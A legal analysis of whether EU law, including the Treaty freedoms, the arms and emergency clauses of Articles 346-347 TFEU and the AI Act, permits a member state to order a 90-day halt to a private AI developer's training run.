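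*Groenveld* is about exports of goods, though, and in *Alpine Investments* the Court did not apply such a narrow test to services. Online access to a model is a service, although copies of a model that a company sells might count as goods. The link between stopping a training run and cross-border services is closest when the customer has bought the training itself. The French developer Mistral AI offers custom model training as a product, and its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, a funding announcement from September 2026, names the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML among its clients. If a French minister stopped a run that Mistral was carrying out for a Dutch client, the order would directly block a service between two member states.

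If the company had shareholders in other member states, it could also invoke the free movement of capital, but that argument would be weaker. The order might reduce the value of their shares, but it would not affect their right to buy or hold them.

The order in the basic example would probably come within EU law. The main doubt is whether delaying a future model restricts cross-border services directly enough. If it does, the company can also rely on the Charter, because the Court held in *Pfleger* (2014) that a state is implementing EU law when it restricts the freedom to provide services and then defends the restriction. Advocate General Biondi's Opinion in the Lithuanian procurement cases supports the same result.

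### Changing one fact at a time

Whether the order falls outside EU law depends on the facts, and some versions of the order are much harder to classify than others. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou call the scope of EU law on surveillance and national security "unclear and convoluted", even though the Court has ruled in that area many times. The confidence levels below are rough judgments.

| Change to the example | Likely classification | Confidence |
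|---|---|---|
| None | Within EU law | Fairly high |
| The developer works only for the defence ministry | Outside EU law, apart from any EU rules on the defence contract | Moderate |
| The developer has military and civilian clients | Within EU law, unless the order covers only a military project | Fairly high |
| The state switches off its own computer, on which it is training its own model | Outside EU law | High |
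| The state switches off its own computer, on which a company is renting time | Within EU law | Low |
| Officials seize the company's servers | Within EU law | Fairly high |
| The company has no foreign owner, customer or supplier | Outside the Treaty freedoms, though EU legislation may still apply | High on the freedoms, low on the legislation |

If the state stops its own research on its own computer, no company loses any business and there is no EU rule for anyone to invoke. The harder version is a national supercomputer on which a private company is training a model when the government cuts off its access. The state acts by itself here, but the Latvian penalty-points case shows that this is not always enough to avoid EU law. The Treaty freedoms also bind public authorities when they do business with companies. In the government's favour, an owner can normally decide how to use its own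 machine, and no general rule of EU law entitles a company to time on a public computer. The Court could go either way. (Some of Europe's largest public supercomputers belong wholly or partly to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, so a government could not treat them simply as its own.)

Sending officials to take away the company's servers is also direct state action in the literal sense, because nobody at the company has to do anything, but the Court has not treated seizures as outside EU law for that reason. If it did, a government could escape review by using more force. In *Pfleger*, the Austrian authorities had seized gaming machines that they believed were unlicensed, and the Court examined the law behind the seizures under the freedom to provide services. Whether the state stops a company by letter or by removing its equipment matters much less for that freedom than whether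 it prevents the company from serving its customers.

If an intelligence service secretly sabotaged the run, the case would be harder to classify. Customers would be affected just as they would be by a seizure, but governments would argue that covert operations are among the activities Article 4(2) most clearly reserves to them. The company might also never learn who was responsible, and so not know whom to sue.

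### Developers that work for the armed forces

A developer whose only client is the defence ministry is in a weaker position, partly because the state has other ways to stop it. The ministry can suspend the contract, or the state can withdraw the company's clearance to see national secrets, and after *Protectus* that withdrawal is largely a matter for national law. If the minister uses the national security statute instead, the order still regulates a private company, but it also decides whether the armed forces will get a particular system. That decision resembles the choices of military organisation that the Court left to Germany in *Dory*. A company with no customers in other member states can also make little use of Article 56.

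Confidence is only moderate here because EU law regulates defence contracts, subject to the exception for essential security interests in Article 346 TFEU. The Court has also repeatedly refused to exempt all military matters from EU law, most recently in the case of the Slovenian soldier on guard duty.

AI developers often have both military and commercial clients. France's armed forces ministry, the Ministère des Armées, reported in March 2025 that its defence AI agency, AMIAD, had signed a cooperation agreement with Mistral. A three-year framework contract followed in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The contract lets the armed forces use Mistral's models, software and services, and it also covers public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service, according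 to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on subjects including robotics and embedded systems. Mistral also supplies Airbus, ASML and the bank HSBC.

A defence contract does not make a private AI developer part of the state. If a training run would produce a general-purpose model that civilian customers will also use, an order to stop it restricts the company's services to them, however the defence ministry planned to use the model. The order would probably fall outside EU law only if it covered a separate military project, such as software for a drone. A court would therefore look at the particular run, not the company's list of clients. That would favour a developer that keeps its military and civilian work apart.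 Where one run serves both, the government would probably have to defend the whole order under EU law.

French policy also distinguishes between military and general AI. In June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, on the same level as deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (Ministère des Armées, 2026) defines defence AI as AI built into systems for using or suppressing force. The declaration's stated purpose is to let the ministry buy AI faster, in weeks instead of months where necessary. A general-purpose language model does not meet the definition until somebody builds it into such a system, so the declaration would give little support to an order against a civilian training run.

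### When everything happens in one member state

The Treaty freedoms protect business between member states, so they do not help a company whose case has no connection with another member state. The leading ruling concerns Fernand Ullens de Schooten, who ran a medical laboratory in Belgium. Under Belgian law, public health insurance paid for tests only if doctors, pharmacists or chemistry graduates operated the laboratory. The authorities suspended his laboratory's authorisation for twelve months in 1999 and again in 2000, and the laboratory became insolvent that year. Belgian courts also convicted him of concealing that it was operating illegally. He sued the Belgian state for about €35 million, arguing that the rule had breached EU law.

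His claim failed at the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Fernand Ullens de Schooten v État belge* (2016). He was a Belgian suing Belgium over a laboratory in Belgium, and the freedoms to set up business, provide services and move capital do not apply to a situation "confined in all respects within a single Member State". The precedent is discouraging for a wholly domestic AI company, because the Treaty freedoms gave the laboratory's owner no rights even though the authorities had suspended the business for far longer than 90 days.

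Before 2016 the Court had often answered questions from national courts in purely domestic disputes, without making clear when it would do so. Sarmiento (2016), in *The purely internal situation in free movement rules*, called this a "traditionally chaotic and obscure area" and welcomed the ruling for putting some order into it. The Court listed four situations in which it may still answer:

- companies from other member states might want to carry on the same activity in the country concerned;
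- the claimant is asking a court to annul provisions that also apply to people from other member states;
- national law gives the state's own nationals the same rights that EU law would give to other EU nationals in their position;
- national law has chosen to apply the EU rule to domestic cases.

The national court has to explain which of these connections exists, and the Court of Justice will not presume one. In a later Belgian dispute over a public body's right of first refusal on building land, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) refused to answer the national court's questions because everything had happened in one member state.

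Because of these exceptions, a domestic AI company would have a better chance of getting its case before the Court of Justice if national law let it challenge the statute behind the 90-day order, rather than only the order. The order is addressed to that company alone and doesn't show how foreign developers would be treated. But the statute presumably applies to any developer in the country, including foreign ones that might want to train models there.

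The European Commission faces no such obstacle. It sued Belgium over the laboratory rule in 1985, and the Court considered the case on its merits and decided for Belgium in 1987. The Court explained in *Ullens de Schooten* that in an infringement action it examines whether a national measure could in general deter companies from other member states, regardless of any particular claimant's circumstances.

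The restriction also concerns only the Treaty freedoms. EU legislation often covers purely domestic situations, such as those of the Latvian driver and the Slovenian soldier. In *Visser Vastgoed* (2018), the Court held that the EU Services Directive's rules on setting up a business, which among other things limit permit requirements, apply even when everything happens in one member state. A domestic developer might be able to use the directive to challenge a permit system for training runs, but would find it harder to challenge a single stop order that way. For such a company, much would depend on whether the AI Act applies.

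Few large developers are in this position. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 in a round led by the South Korean company Samsung, with Luxembourg among the new investors. The Dutch company ASML had led the previous round. Mistral reports that it operates in 20 countries and works with more than 125 large companies. Article 56 covers only customers in other member states, so ASML would help Mistral's case but a client in London would not. The free movement of capital extends to investors from outside the EU, such as Samsung, but it is the weaker argument against a stop order.

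Even a young company with no foreign clients may have a relevant cross-border connection. If it rents computing power from a data centre in another member state, it is buying a cross-border service, and an order to stop its training run interferes with that purchase. The Court held in *Alpine Investments* that the freedom to provide services also protects offers to potential customers. An AI developer's situation would be purely internal only if it had a domestic data centre, domestic owners and no plans to sell abroad. A small local firm could meet these conditions, but it is unlikely to be training a model that a government fears.

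### The government's best case

Suppose the minister has serious evidence that the finished model could help someone kill a large part of the population. Preventing that is about the most basic thing a state does, and if Article 4(2) reserves anything to the member states, it should reserve this. In 2020 the Court said that the "mere fact" of a security purpose does not make EU law inapplicable, but it was dealing with phone records and with directives that already regulated phone companies. A government could argue that an extreme danger is more than a mere purpose.

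The government could also argue that the *Dory* ruling on conscription already allows such an order. If a state can conscript a young man to defend its territory without EU law applying, it would be strange for EU law to apply when the state orders a company to leave some computers idle for 90 days for the same reason.

There is also a practical argument. If a government wrongly stops a company, the company loses three months, but if a judge wrongly lifts the order, the harm may be impossible to undo.

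This argument is serious, but the Court would probably reject it. The Court's 2020 definition of national security includes direct threats to the population, and the Court used that definition to decide what a state may justify under EU law. If such a threat took a measure outside EU law, the Court would have had little reason to rank national security above the other grounds for restricting rights.

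The Court has also ruled on measures against threats to survival. In *Campus Oil* (1984), Ireland made petrol importers buy part of their supply from a state-owned refinery so that the country would not depend entirely on foreign fuel. The Court accepted that a country's institutions, its public services and even the survival of its inhabitants depend on oil. It still treated the Irish rule as a restriction on trade that public security could justify, and it limited how much Ireland could make importers buy. That ruling is older than Article 4(2), but the Court took a similar approach in 2023, when it reviewed a Belgian ban on non-essential travel during the Covid-19 pandemic, a danger to the whole population, and accepted such bans on certain conditions.

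The conscription argument is harder to answer. The Court explained in the Slovenian case that EU law has no rules on compulsory military service. It does have rules on companies that sell services across borders. Because of the powers that member states have given the Union, EU law protects a company's business more closely than a year of a conscript's life, which a government may find odd. Conscription also concerns how a state builds its own armed forces, whereas the stop order regulates a civilian business.

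Judges have reason to be cautious about overruling the minister, and especially about suspending the order while the case continues, because wrongly blocking the order could do more harm than wrongly upholding it. That does not justify removing judicial review altogether. If the government alone decides whether a danger is extreme enough for the exemption, the exemption would be open to claims like Poland's about "cultural security". If a court decides, the government has to present its evidence anyway, but once it had proved an extreme danger, it would not have to show that a milder measure would have failed.

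A government facing a real catastrophe would have some chance of persuading the Court to adopt such a test. But the Court could not easily limit the exemption to AI, since governments would ask for it in data retention cases too. It would more likely keep the order within EU law and review it leniently, as it did with the Royal Marines.

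## Can the Treaty's arms and emergency clauses cover such an order?

If EU law governs the 90-day order, the government can defend it under the ordinary public security exceptions, each of which applies to one freedom. But it might first try Article 346 TFEU, on arms and secrets, or Article 347, on emergencies, because these can override any rule in the Treaty.

Article 346 almost certainly does not cover an order against a civilian developer. Article 347 is harder to rule out, because the Court of Justice has said very little about what it means. (Both clauses date from the 1950s and had other numbers in the older cases. The present numbers are used here throughout.)

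### Is an AI model war material?

Article 346(1)(b) TFEU covers measures that a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests and that are connected with "the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material". Stopping production is as closely connected with production as subsidising it, so the clause could in principle authorise a halt. The government would have difficulty, however, showing that the developer's AI counts as arms, munitions or war material.

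The clause applies to a list of products that the Council drew up on 15 April 1958 and can change only unanimously. The list has fifteen categories, including firearms, tanks, warships and, in the copy posted by the blog Grahnlaw (2009), military electronic equipment. Software has no category of its own, but EU legislators have described the list as generic and want it read broadly as technology changes. However, they also say that it includes only equipment designed, developed and produced for specifically military purposes. Under the clause, a measure must also not harm competition in products "not intended for specifically military purposes".

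A state can lose an Article 346 case even when the goods are military equipment. Between 1998 and 2002 Finland imported such equipment from outside the EU without charging the customs duties that help fund the EU budget. It claimed wide discretion under Article 346 and said customs paperwork might expose details it had promised the selling countries to keep secret. In *European Commission v Republic of Finland* (2009) the Court held that a state cannot depart from the Treaty "based on no more than reliance on" its security interests. The state must prove that it needs the exception, as Austria later had to do for its passport printing. Finland could not, because the officials who handled the paperwork were bound by confidentiality. Five other states lost similar cases on the same day, according to a press notice from the European Court of Justice (2009). In the case against Italy, the European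 Court of Justice (2009) said its conclusion applied all the more to equipment with both civil and military uses.

The Court dealt with such equipment more fully in *Insinööritoimisto InsTiimi Oy* (2012). The Finnish Defence Forces had bought a tilting turntable for electromagnetic measurements without the tender that EU rules normally require. They wanted it for simulated combat, but civilian industry could use much the same equipment. The Court held that the intended military use was not enough to exempt the purchase. Teare, Nelson and Campos explain in *European Court of Justice Mandates Broader Use of Competitive Tendering* (2012) that the maker must have specially designed and developed the product for military use, or substantially modified it for that purpose. The state must also show that a competitive tender could not protect the security interest at stake.

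Italy had already tried a similar argument in 2008. According to Nordic Procurement Enforcement, a collection of procurement case law, Italy claimed that the arms clause covered its purchase of helicopters without a tender, since the helicopters were dual-use. The legal database Lexploria reproduces the Court's reply that purchases of equipment whose military use is "hardly certain" must follow the ordinary procurement rules.

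A civilian general-purpose model does not meet this test. Its developer trains it to do many kinds of work, and soldiers who use it to summarise reports do not turn it into war material. The test in *InsTiimi* depends on what the maker designed the product for, not on the worst use somebody could make of it. The model therefore falls outside the arms clause even though the government might argue that the ability to design a pathogen makes it a weapon, whatever the developer calls it. If possible misuse were enough, the clause would also cover fertiliser, which people have used to make bombs.

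The answer changes if the developer makes a military version. Suppose it trains a finished general model further to choose targets for a missile system. The second run produces something substantially modified for military use, so the government could plausibly stop that run under Article 346(1)(b) if it proved the need. The government could not use the military version as a reason to stop the original run, because that would also delay the civilian product and give the developer's competitors a three-month gain. The clause forbids that kind of effect on civilian competition.

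Governments have much more freedom once the product is clearly a weapon. SVW's *Finland and Sweden secure key arms procurement under EU security exemption* reports that Finland's Market Court upheld a long-term arms agreement under Article 346 TFEU in May 2024, partly because the products were on the 1958 list. Loyens & Loeff's *Belgian State Council confirms wide discretion under Article 346 TFEU* reports that the Belgian court also gave the government wide discretion when the German gun maker Heckler & Koch challenged a firearms contract. Both cases concerned arms, and neither ruling turns a civilian product into a military one.

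### The right to keep secrets

Article 346(1)(a) also applies outside the arms trade. It lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The government could rely on this if the Commission asked for the classified tests that led the minister to stop the training run. In the Finnish customs case, the Court confirmed that a state may, exceptionally and case by case, send only parts of a document or withhold all of it.

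But the clause only releases the state from a duty to hand over information, and an order to stop training does not withhold information. The clause would not help even if the minister feared that the company would spread dangerous knowledge by releasing the model, because it concerns what the state has to disclose, not what a company publishes. The government also cannot use evidence that it withholds to prove that the order was necessary.

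### How the emergency clause works

The text of *Article 347 (ex Article 297 TEC)* never says directly that a state may depart from the Treaty. It requires the member states to consult each other so that one state's emergency measures do not disrupt the internal market, which implies that a state may take such measures. It lists four situations:

- serious internal disturbances that affect law and order;
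- war;
- serious international tension "constituting a threat of war";
- obligations that the state has accepted in order to maintain peace and international security.

The duty to consult is probably light. In *Article 224 of the Treaty of Rome*, Stefanou and Xanthaki (1995) found that most legal writers thought a state could act without the others' consent, and some thought it could consult them afterwards if its security required this. One writer, Kuyper, believed the article provided only for common action. The text gives Kuyper some support, because the states must consult "with a view to taking together the steps needed". But other member states can challenge emergency measures in court, which would make little sense if they had to agree to the measures first.

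Article 348 applies to both the arms clause and the emergency clause. If a measure taken under either clause distorts competition, the Commission must examine with the state concerned how to adjust it. If the Commission or another member state believes that a government is making "improper use" of either clause, it can go directly to the Court of Justice, without the warning letters that precede an ordinary infringement action. The Court rules in private, which makes it easier for the government to use secret evidence.

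Even a government at war can therefore be taken to the Court for misusing the emergency clause. This makes it harder to argue that Article 4(2) TEU removes the most serious security measures from EU law altogether, since Article 348 would then apply to very little. A government could reply that Article 348 is half a century older than the 2007 sentence on national security.

### Greece's embargo

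The Commission first used this direct route in 1994. On 16 February that year, Greece closed the port of Thessaloniki to trade with the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, now North Macedonia, except for humanitarian transport. Vanhamme (1994), in *Order of the Court in Case C-120/94 R*, explains that Greece wanted its neighbour to stop using the name Macedonia, remove a Greek symbol from its flag and end what Greece saw as hostile propaganda and territorial claims. Greece described the situation as serious international tension constituting a threat of war. The Commission saw it as a political dispute in which Greece was using trade to get its way. *The Enforcement of European Union Law* (1996), a prize-winning student article, reports the Commission's arguments, including that the new state had a very small army while Greece belonged to NATO.

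Accounts differ on whether Greece consulted anyone. According to a statement in the records of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1994), Greece acted without consulting the Commission or the member states. Greece told the Court that it had notified its eleven partners beforehand. Stefanou and Xanthaki thought informing the others was enough, although Stefanou was an adviser to the Hellenic Atlantic Treaty Association and may have favoured the Greek side.

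The Commission asked the Court to suspend Greece's embargo until it gave judgment, and on 29 June 1994 the Court refused. *The Enforcement of European Union Law* lists the Court's four reasons. The Court could not be sure that Greece had broken EU law without examining the case in detail. It also could not make the necessary political judgments at such an early stage, even if it had the power to make them. The Commission had not shown irreparable harm to traders in the EU, and harm to a non-member country did not count. The British government, which considered the embargo unjustified, told Parliament that the refusal did not settle whether the embargo was legal (Hansard, 1994).

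The last two reasons would carry less weight in a dispute over the stop order, because the developer and many of its customers are in the EU. The first two would still apply. A judge with only a few weeks will be as reluctant to assess the danger of a partly trained model as the risk of a Balkan war.

In April 1995 Advocate General Francis Jacobs advised the Court to rule for Greece. He thought that judges have few legal standards for deciding whether international tension amounts to a threat of war, and that they should consider the situation from the point of view of the state concerned. He considered Greece's fear not wholly unreasonable, even if war was a remote prospect. He interpreted internal disturbances more narrowly, as something close to a collapse of public order.

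Greece and its neighbour reached an agreement that September, Greece lifted the embargo, and the Commission withdrew the case. The Court never gave judgment, so Jacobs's Opinion is not settled law, though a government can cite it. In the Finnish customs case fourteen years later, the Court said that the emergency clause, like the arms clause, must be interpreted strictly. That may be consistent with Jacobs's Opinion, because a court can read the four situations narrowly and still defer to the government on whether one of them exists.

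Greece accepted that a state would misuse the clause by relying on it to protect economic interests. So even on Greece's lenient reading, a minister could not rely on the clause to stop one developer so that a national competitor could catch up. But a direct action might achieve little against a short order. In the Greek case, almost a year passed between the Commission's application and the Advocate General's Opinion, by which time a 90-day order would have expired.

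### Can there be an emergency before any harm?

Suppose the minister has good evidence that the finished model would let a small group shut down the national power grid. So far there has been no attack or public disorder.

On a narrow reading, Article 347 does not apply. It covers measures "in the event of" serious internal disturbances, and there is no disturbance yet. The only threat it mentions is a threat of war, which suggests that a threat of internal disorder is not enough. Jacobs's demanding view of internal disturbances and the rule of strict interpretation both support this reading. Stefanou and Xanthaki also cite a textbook for the view that local disturbances qualify only if they require security forces to intervene on a large scale.

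On a broader reading, a state can act before disorder breaks out. Another commentary cited in the same paper counts a serious threat of violence, or of subversion of the constitutional order, as an internal disturbance. It would also limit judges to asking whether a reasonable state would consider the situation serious. The government could add that waiting makes little sense with AI, because stopping the company that trained a dangerous model may achieve nothing once someone has copied the model.

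The narrow reading fits the words better for a purely domestic danger. A clause that can suspend any part of the Treaty should not apply merely because a minister predicts unrest, even if the prediction is reasonable. But the model the minister wants to stop need not have caused the emergency. If criminals had used the company's previous model to cause blackouts and the army was already on the streets, the government could plausibly invoke Article 347 to halt training of a more capable successor, even though the successor had not yet harmed anyone.

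The government has a better argument for acting early if it relies on international tension, because a threat of war comes before the war. If a hostile neighbour had massed troops and threatened to attack the data centre unless the training stopped, a court following Jacobs's approach would probably accept the government's view that this was a threat of war. General rivalry between countries over AI would be much weaker evidence, although Jacobs was willing to accept a distant danger.

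No treaty now requires governments to stop dangerous training runs. If governments signed one, a state could rely on the fourth situation, arguing that it was carrying out an obligation to maintain international security, whether or not the particular model had caused harm.

For most dangers that have not yet caused harm, the ordinary public security exceptions are a better defence, because they do not require the minister to show that an emergency has already begun.

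## Does the AI Act leave a member state room to stop a developer?

The Treaty's public security exceptions are the government's best defence of the 90-day stop order. But member states cannot rely on these exceptions once the EU has fully harmonised a subject, and the company might argue that the AI Act has done this for AI. The government would reply that the Act exempts national security and, in any case, does not regulate training.

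No court has decided this question. The Act probably does not prevent a member state from stopping a training run, though it does not authorise it to do so either. It leaves much less room for a national ban on selling the finished model.

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants, and the general-purpose AI models on which many of them run. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems and gave the European Commission more power over systems built by model developers themselves. It left the national security exclusion unchanged, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

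### What the national security exclusion covers

The exclusion is in Article 2(3), which has applied since 2 February 2025. It protects three things from the Act:

- areas outside the scope of EU law;
- member states' competences concerning national security, "regardless of the type of entity" a state has entrusted with the task;
- AI systems that someone supplies or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever that is.

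The AI Act's exclusion of areas outside EU law adds nothing to the government's case, because a court would still have to turn to Article 4(2) TEU and the Treaty freedoms, under which the order probably falls within EU law.

The exclusion for military and security systems depends on what a system is for, so a minister cannot bring a civilian model under it by declaring the model a threat to national security. The exclusion also covers only systems that are "exclusively" for those purposes. Under recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act. If a company sells the same assistant to an army and a bank, it must make the assistant comply, although the army's own use of it remains outside the Act. Even a purely military system comes under the Act if somebody uses it temporarily for another purpose, such as humanitarian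 work.

The government's best text is the clause on competences. The phrase about entrusted entities does not cover the developer. A state entrusts a company with a security task when, for example, it hires the company to analyse satellite images for an intelligence service. Here the minister has only ordered the developer to stop its own commercial work, and obeying a security order is not the same as carrying out a security task for the state. If it were, every business subject to a security law would count as an entrusted entity, and the word "entrusted" would have no effect.

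But the government does not need the company to be an entrusted entity, because the minister clearly is one. It can argue, on a reasonable reading of the text, that stopping a dangerous private project is among the competences that the Act "shall not, in any event, affect". That reading protects the minister's power only from the Act, not from the rest of EU law.

### Were the lawmakers answering the Court?

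The e-Privacy Directive excludes security "activities" without specifying who must carry them out, which let the Court apply the actor test in 2020. The AI Act, by contrast, states twice that its exclusion applies whatever type of entity carries out the activities.

This was probably deliberate. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to 2021, when member states put an almost identical exclusion into their draft of a new e-Privacy Regulation. That regulation never became law, but the wording reappeared in the AI Act. Vogiatzoglou regards it as the governments' response to *La Quadrature du Net* and argues that it conflicts with the Court's case law, which would prevail because it interprets the treaties.

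The conflict is smaller than this suggests, because the 2020 rulings determined the scope of one directive, largely from its wording, and legislators may give a new law a narrower scope. But legislators cannot change what Article 4(2) TEU means or set aside the Charter and the Treaty freedoms. If an intelligence service hires a software company to run a face-recognition system solely for national security, the AI Act does not apply, even though a private company is doing the work. EU data protection law may still apply to the company, as the Verfassungsblog article also points out.

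EU lawmakers addressed the actor test, but mainly for companies that work for the security services. A developer that the state wants to stop is not working for them.

### When EU rules replace the Treaty's exceptions

In *Hedley Lomas* (1996), the United Kingdom refused a licence to export live sheep to Spain because it believed that some Spanish slaughterhouses were ignoring EU rules on stunning animals. The Treaty lets states restrict exports to protect animals. The Court held that the United Kingdom could not use that exception because a directive already harmonised the protection in question, even though the directive included no penalties or procedure for checking compliance.

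A company challenging a halt would start with recital 1 of the AI Act, which states that a member state may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. The Act does authorise some restrictions, such as in Article 2(11), which lets states give workers more protection when employers use AI, but no article authorises a state to halt training.

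*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, supports a broad view of this effect. It calls the Act a "constitutional oddity" because it occupies almost the whole field of policy on AI systems while placing substantive duties on only a few of them. If so, the lack of an EU rule on a particular system may reflect a choice to leave that system unregulated, and governments cannot assume that they may write their own rule.

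The argument is strong for systems on the market, but weaker for a model in training. A recital helps to interpret the articles but is not binding by itself, and the Court does not let it contradict them. Under Article 1, the Act harmonises the rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing them on the market, and it does not mention development for either. Recital 1 also refers only to AI systems, and under recital 97 a model is not a system until somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

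*Campus Oil*, the 1984 case about Irish petrol, also counts against the company. The EU already had rules on sharing oil in a crisis, but the Court let Ireland rely on public security because those rules did not guarantee the country enough fuel for its minimum needs. Harmonisation therefore removes a national exception only where the EU rules provide the necessary protection. In the British case, a directive protected the animals, and the dispute was about enforcing it. A government could argue that the AI Act, by contrast, protects nobody from a training run that is itself dangerous, for instance because someone might steal the model before its release.

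A government could also cite recital 9, which leaves room for national laws that limit the use of AI for legitimate aims other than the Act's own, provided they comply with EU law. Its examples are labour law and the protection of minors, where those laws are not specific to AI. A general national security statute fits that description better than a law on dangerous AI models. But the recital mentions only limits on use. The Act's own aims also include protecting health and safety, so a minister who cites a risk to the population is partly pursuing one of those aims.

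Under Article 114 TFEU, the Act's main legal basis, a state may also ask the Commission for permission to keep an older national rule that departs from harmonised EU rules, on grounds that include public security. The Commission has six months to decide. A government could use this procedure in advance to protect an existing statute, but it would be too slow to stop a training run planned for next week.

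### Does the Act regulate training?

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or enter service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of answers for the public, confirms that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to the Act. Training a new commercial model is development of this kind. (The separate exclusion in Article 2(6) covers only models that someone develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research, so a company that intends to sell its model cannot use it.)

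However, some duties on developers of the most capable models begin before release. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. According to recital 112, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance. Article 55 then requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise from development, and to protect the model against theft.

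In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission took the view that a model's life cycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. On that view, a developer has to manage systemic risks while the model is still in training. This helps the developer more than the government, because the more the Act regulates training, the easier it is to argue that national exceptions no longer apply.

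But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and they are difficult to reconcile with Article 2(8). According to recital 97, the duties on general-purpose models apply once a model is on the market, and the definition does not cover models still in development. One way to reconcile the texts is that a developer must have managed a model's risks from the start of training only if it later sells the model. The duty to notify is an exception, since it can arise during training.

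A developer might finish a model but keep it for internal use. Recital 97 exempts most models used purely for internal processes, but adds that those with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This suggests that the legislators did not want a developer to avoid the Act by not selling its most dangerous model. However, recitals are not binding, and this one offers little guidance on a model that is half-trained.

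The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, goes further than the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But the company still decides whether to stop, and in the omnibus the European Parliament and Council say such codes have "limited legal effect".

Even on the broadest reading, the Act regulates how a developer manages the risks of a training run but has no rule on when a public authority may stop one.

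### Who can act, and from when?

The dates below follow Article 113 as amended, which EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce them apply from 2 August 2026. Developers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

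| Power | Who has it | Applies from | Can it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate general-purpose models and request measures (Articles 92 and 93) | Commission | 2 August 2026 | Probably not before release |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall AI systems built on the developer's own model (Articles 75 and 75a) | Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall other AI systems that break the Act and pose a risk (Articles 79 to 81) | National authorities | 2 August 2026 | No |
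| Require action on high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous (Article 82) | National authorities | 2 August 2026, but high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest | No |

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These measures apply to models on the market, so they do not cover a model that the developer has not yet released.

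The Commission can also request "mitigation measures" if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. Pausing a training run could count as mitigation in the ordinary sense. But the evaluation must concern a general-purpose AI model, and a model still in development does not meet the Act's definition. The power is more useful if the company is further training a model that is already on the market. The Commission could then plausibly ask for a pause, especially if it treats the additional training as part of that model's life cycle.

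National authorities have no enforcement powers over the models themselves. They can act against AI systems, usually by giving the company a chance to correct the problem and then provisionally banning the system in their own country. If the Commission or another member state objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified. Article 82 looks the most promising for a government because it applies even when the system breaks no rule. But it covers only high-risk systems, a category for uses such as recruitment and policing, and the measures must make the system safe for the market. It does not apply to a general-purpose model in training.

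The omnibus narrowed national powers further. The AI Office now has exclusive power to enforce the Act against a developer for a chatbot built on the developer's own model. National authorities keep enforcement power over some systems, including those that help to run critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. For the rest, a national authority that suspects a breach must ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is longer than a 90-day halt would last.

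### Would a national halt conflict with the Act?

On the company's reading, the Act already settles who deals with dangerous models. Recital 110 lists the dangers that the minister fears (biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and interference with critical infrastructure) among the systemic risks of general-purpose models. An order based on those dangers would therefore be a national decision about systemic risk, and only the Commission may enforce the Act on that subject. If no authority can stop training, that is because the legislators chose to leave development free, as recital 1 suggests. A state could not make up for the missing power itself, just as the United Kingdom could not in the case about sheep.

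A practical argument also supports this reading. If each of the 27 governments could halt a training run whenever its own experts disagreed with the Commission, a developer could comply with every duty in the Act and still be unable to finish a model.

On the government's reading, the Act starts to apply at release, apart from the notification duty and some preparation for the later duties. Article 2(8) requires developers to conduct work before release "in accordance with applicable Union law", which includes the Treaty freedoms and their public security exceptions. Article 88 makes the Commission the only enforcer of the Act's duties on models, but the minister is not enforcing those duties, because the order rests on a national statute and on a threat to one country. Article 2(3) would in any case preserve the state's national security competences.

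The government's reading is more convincing for a new model in training, mainly because Article 2(8) is binding and recital 1 is not. *Campus Oil* also supports it, since nobody can use the Act to stop the run. Even on that reading, Article 2(8) leaves the rest of EU law in force, and a provision that the Act does not affect national competences does not expand them. The company could therefore still rely on Article 56 TFEU, and the government would have to justify the order.

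Other national measures would be easier to challenge under the Act. A permanent licensing system for all large training runs would look much more like it was competing with the Act than a single emergency order does, although Article 2(8) would still help the government. If the order stopped further training of a model that customers already use, the company could argue that the exclusion for development no longer applies and that the Commission should decide.

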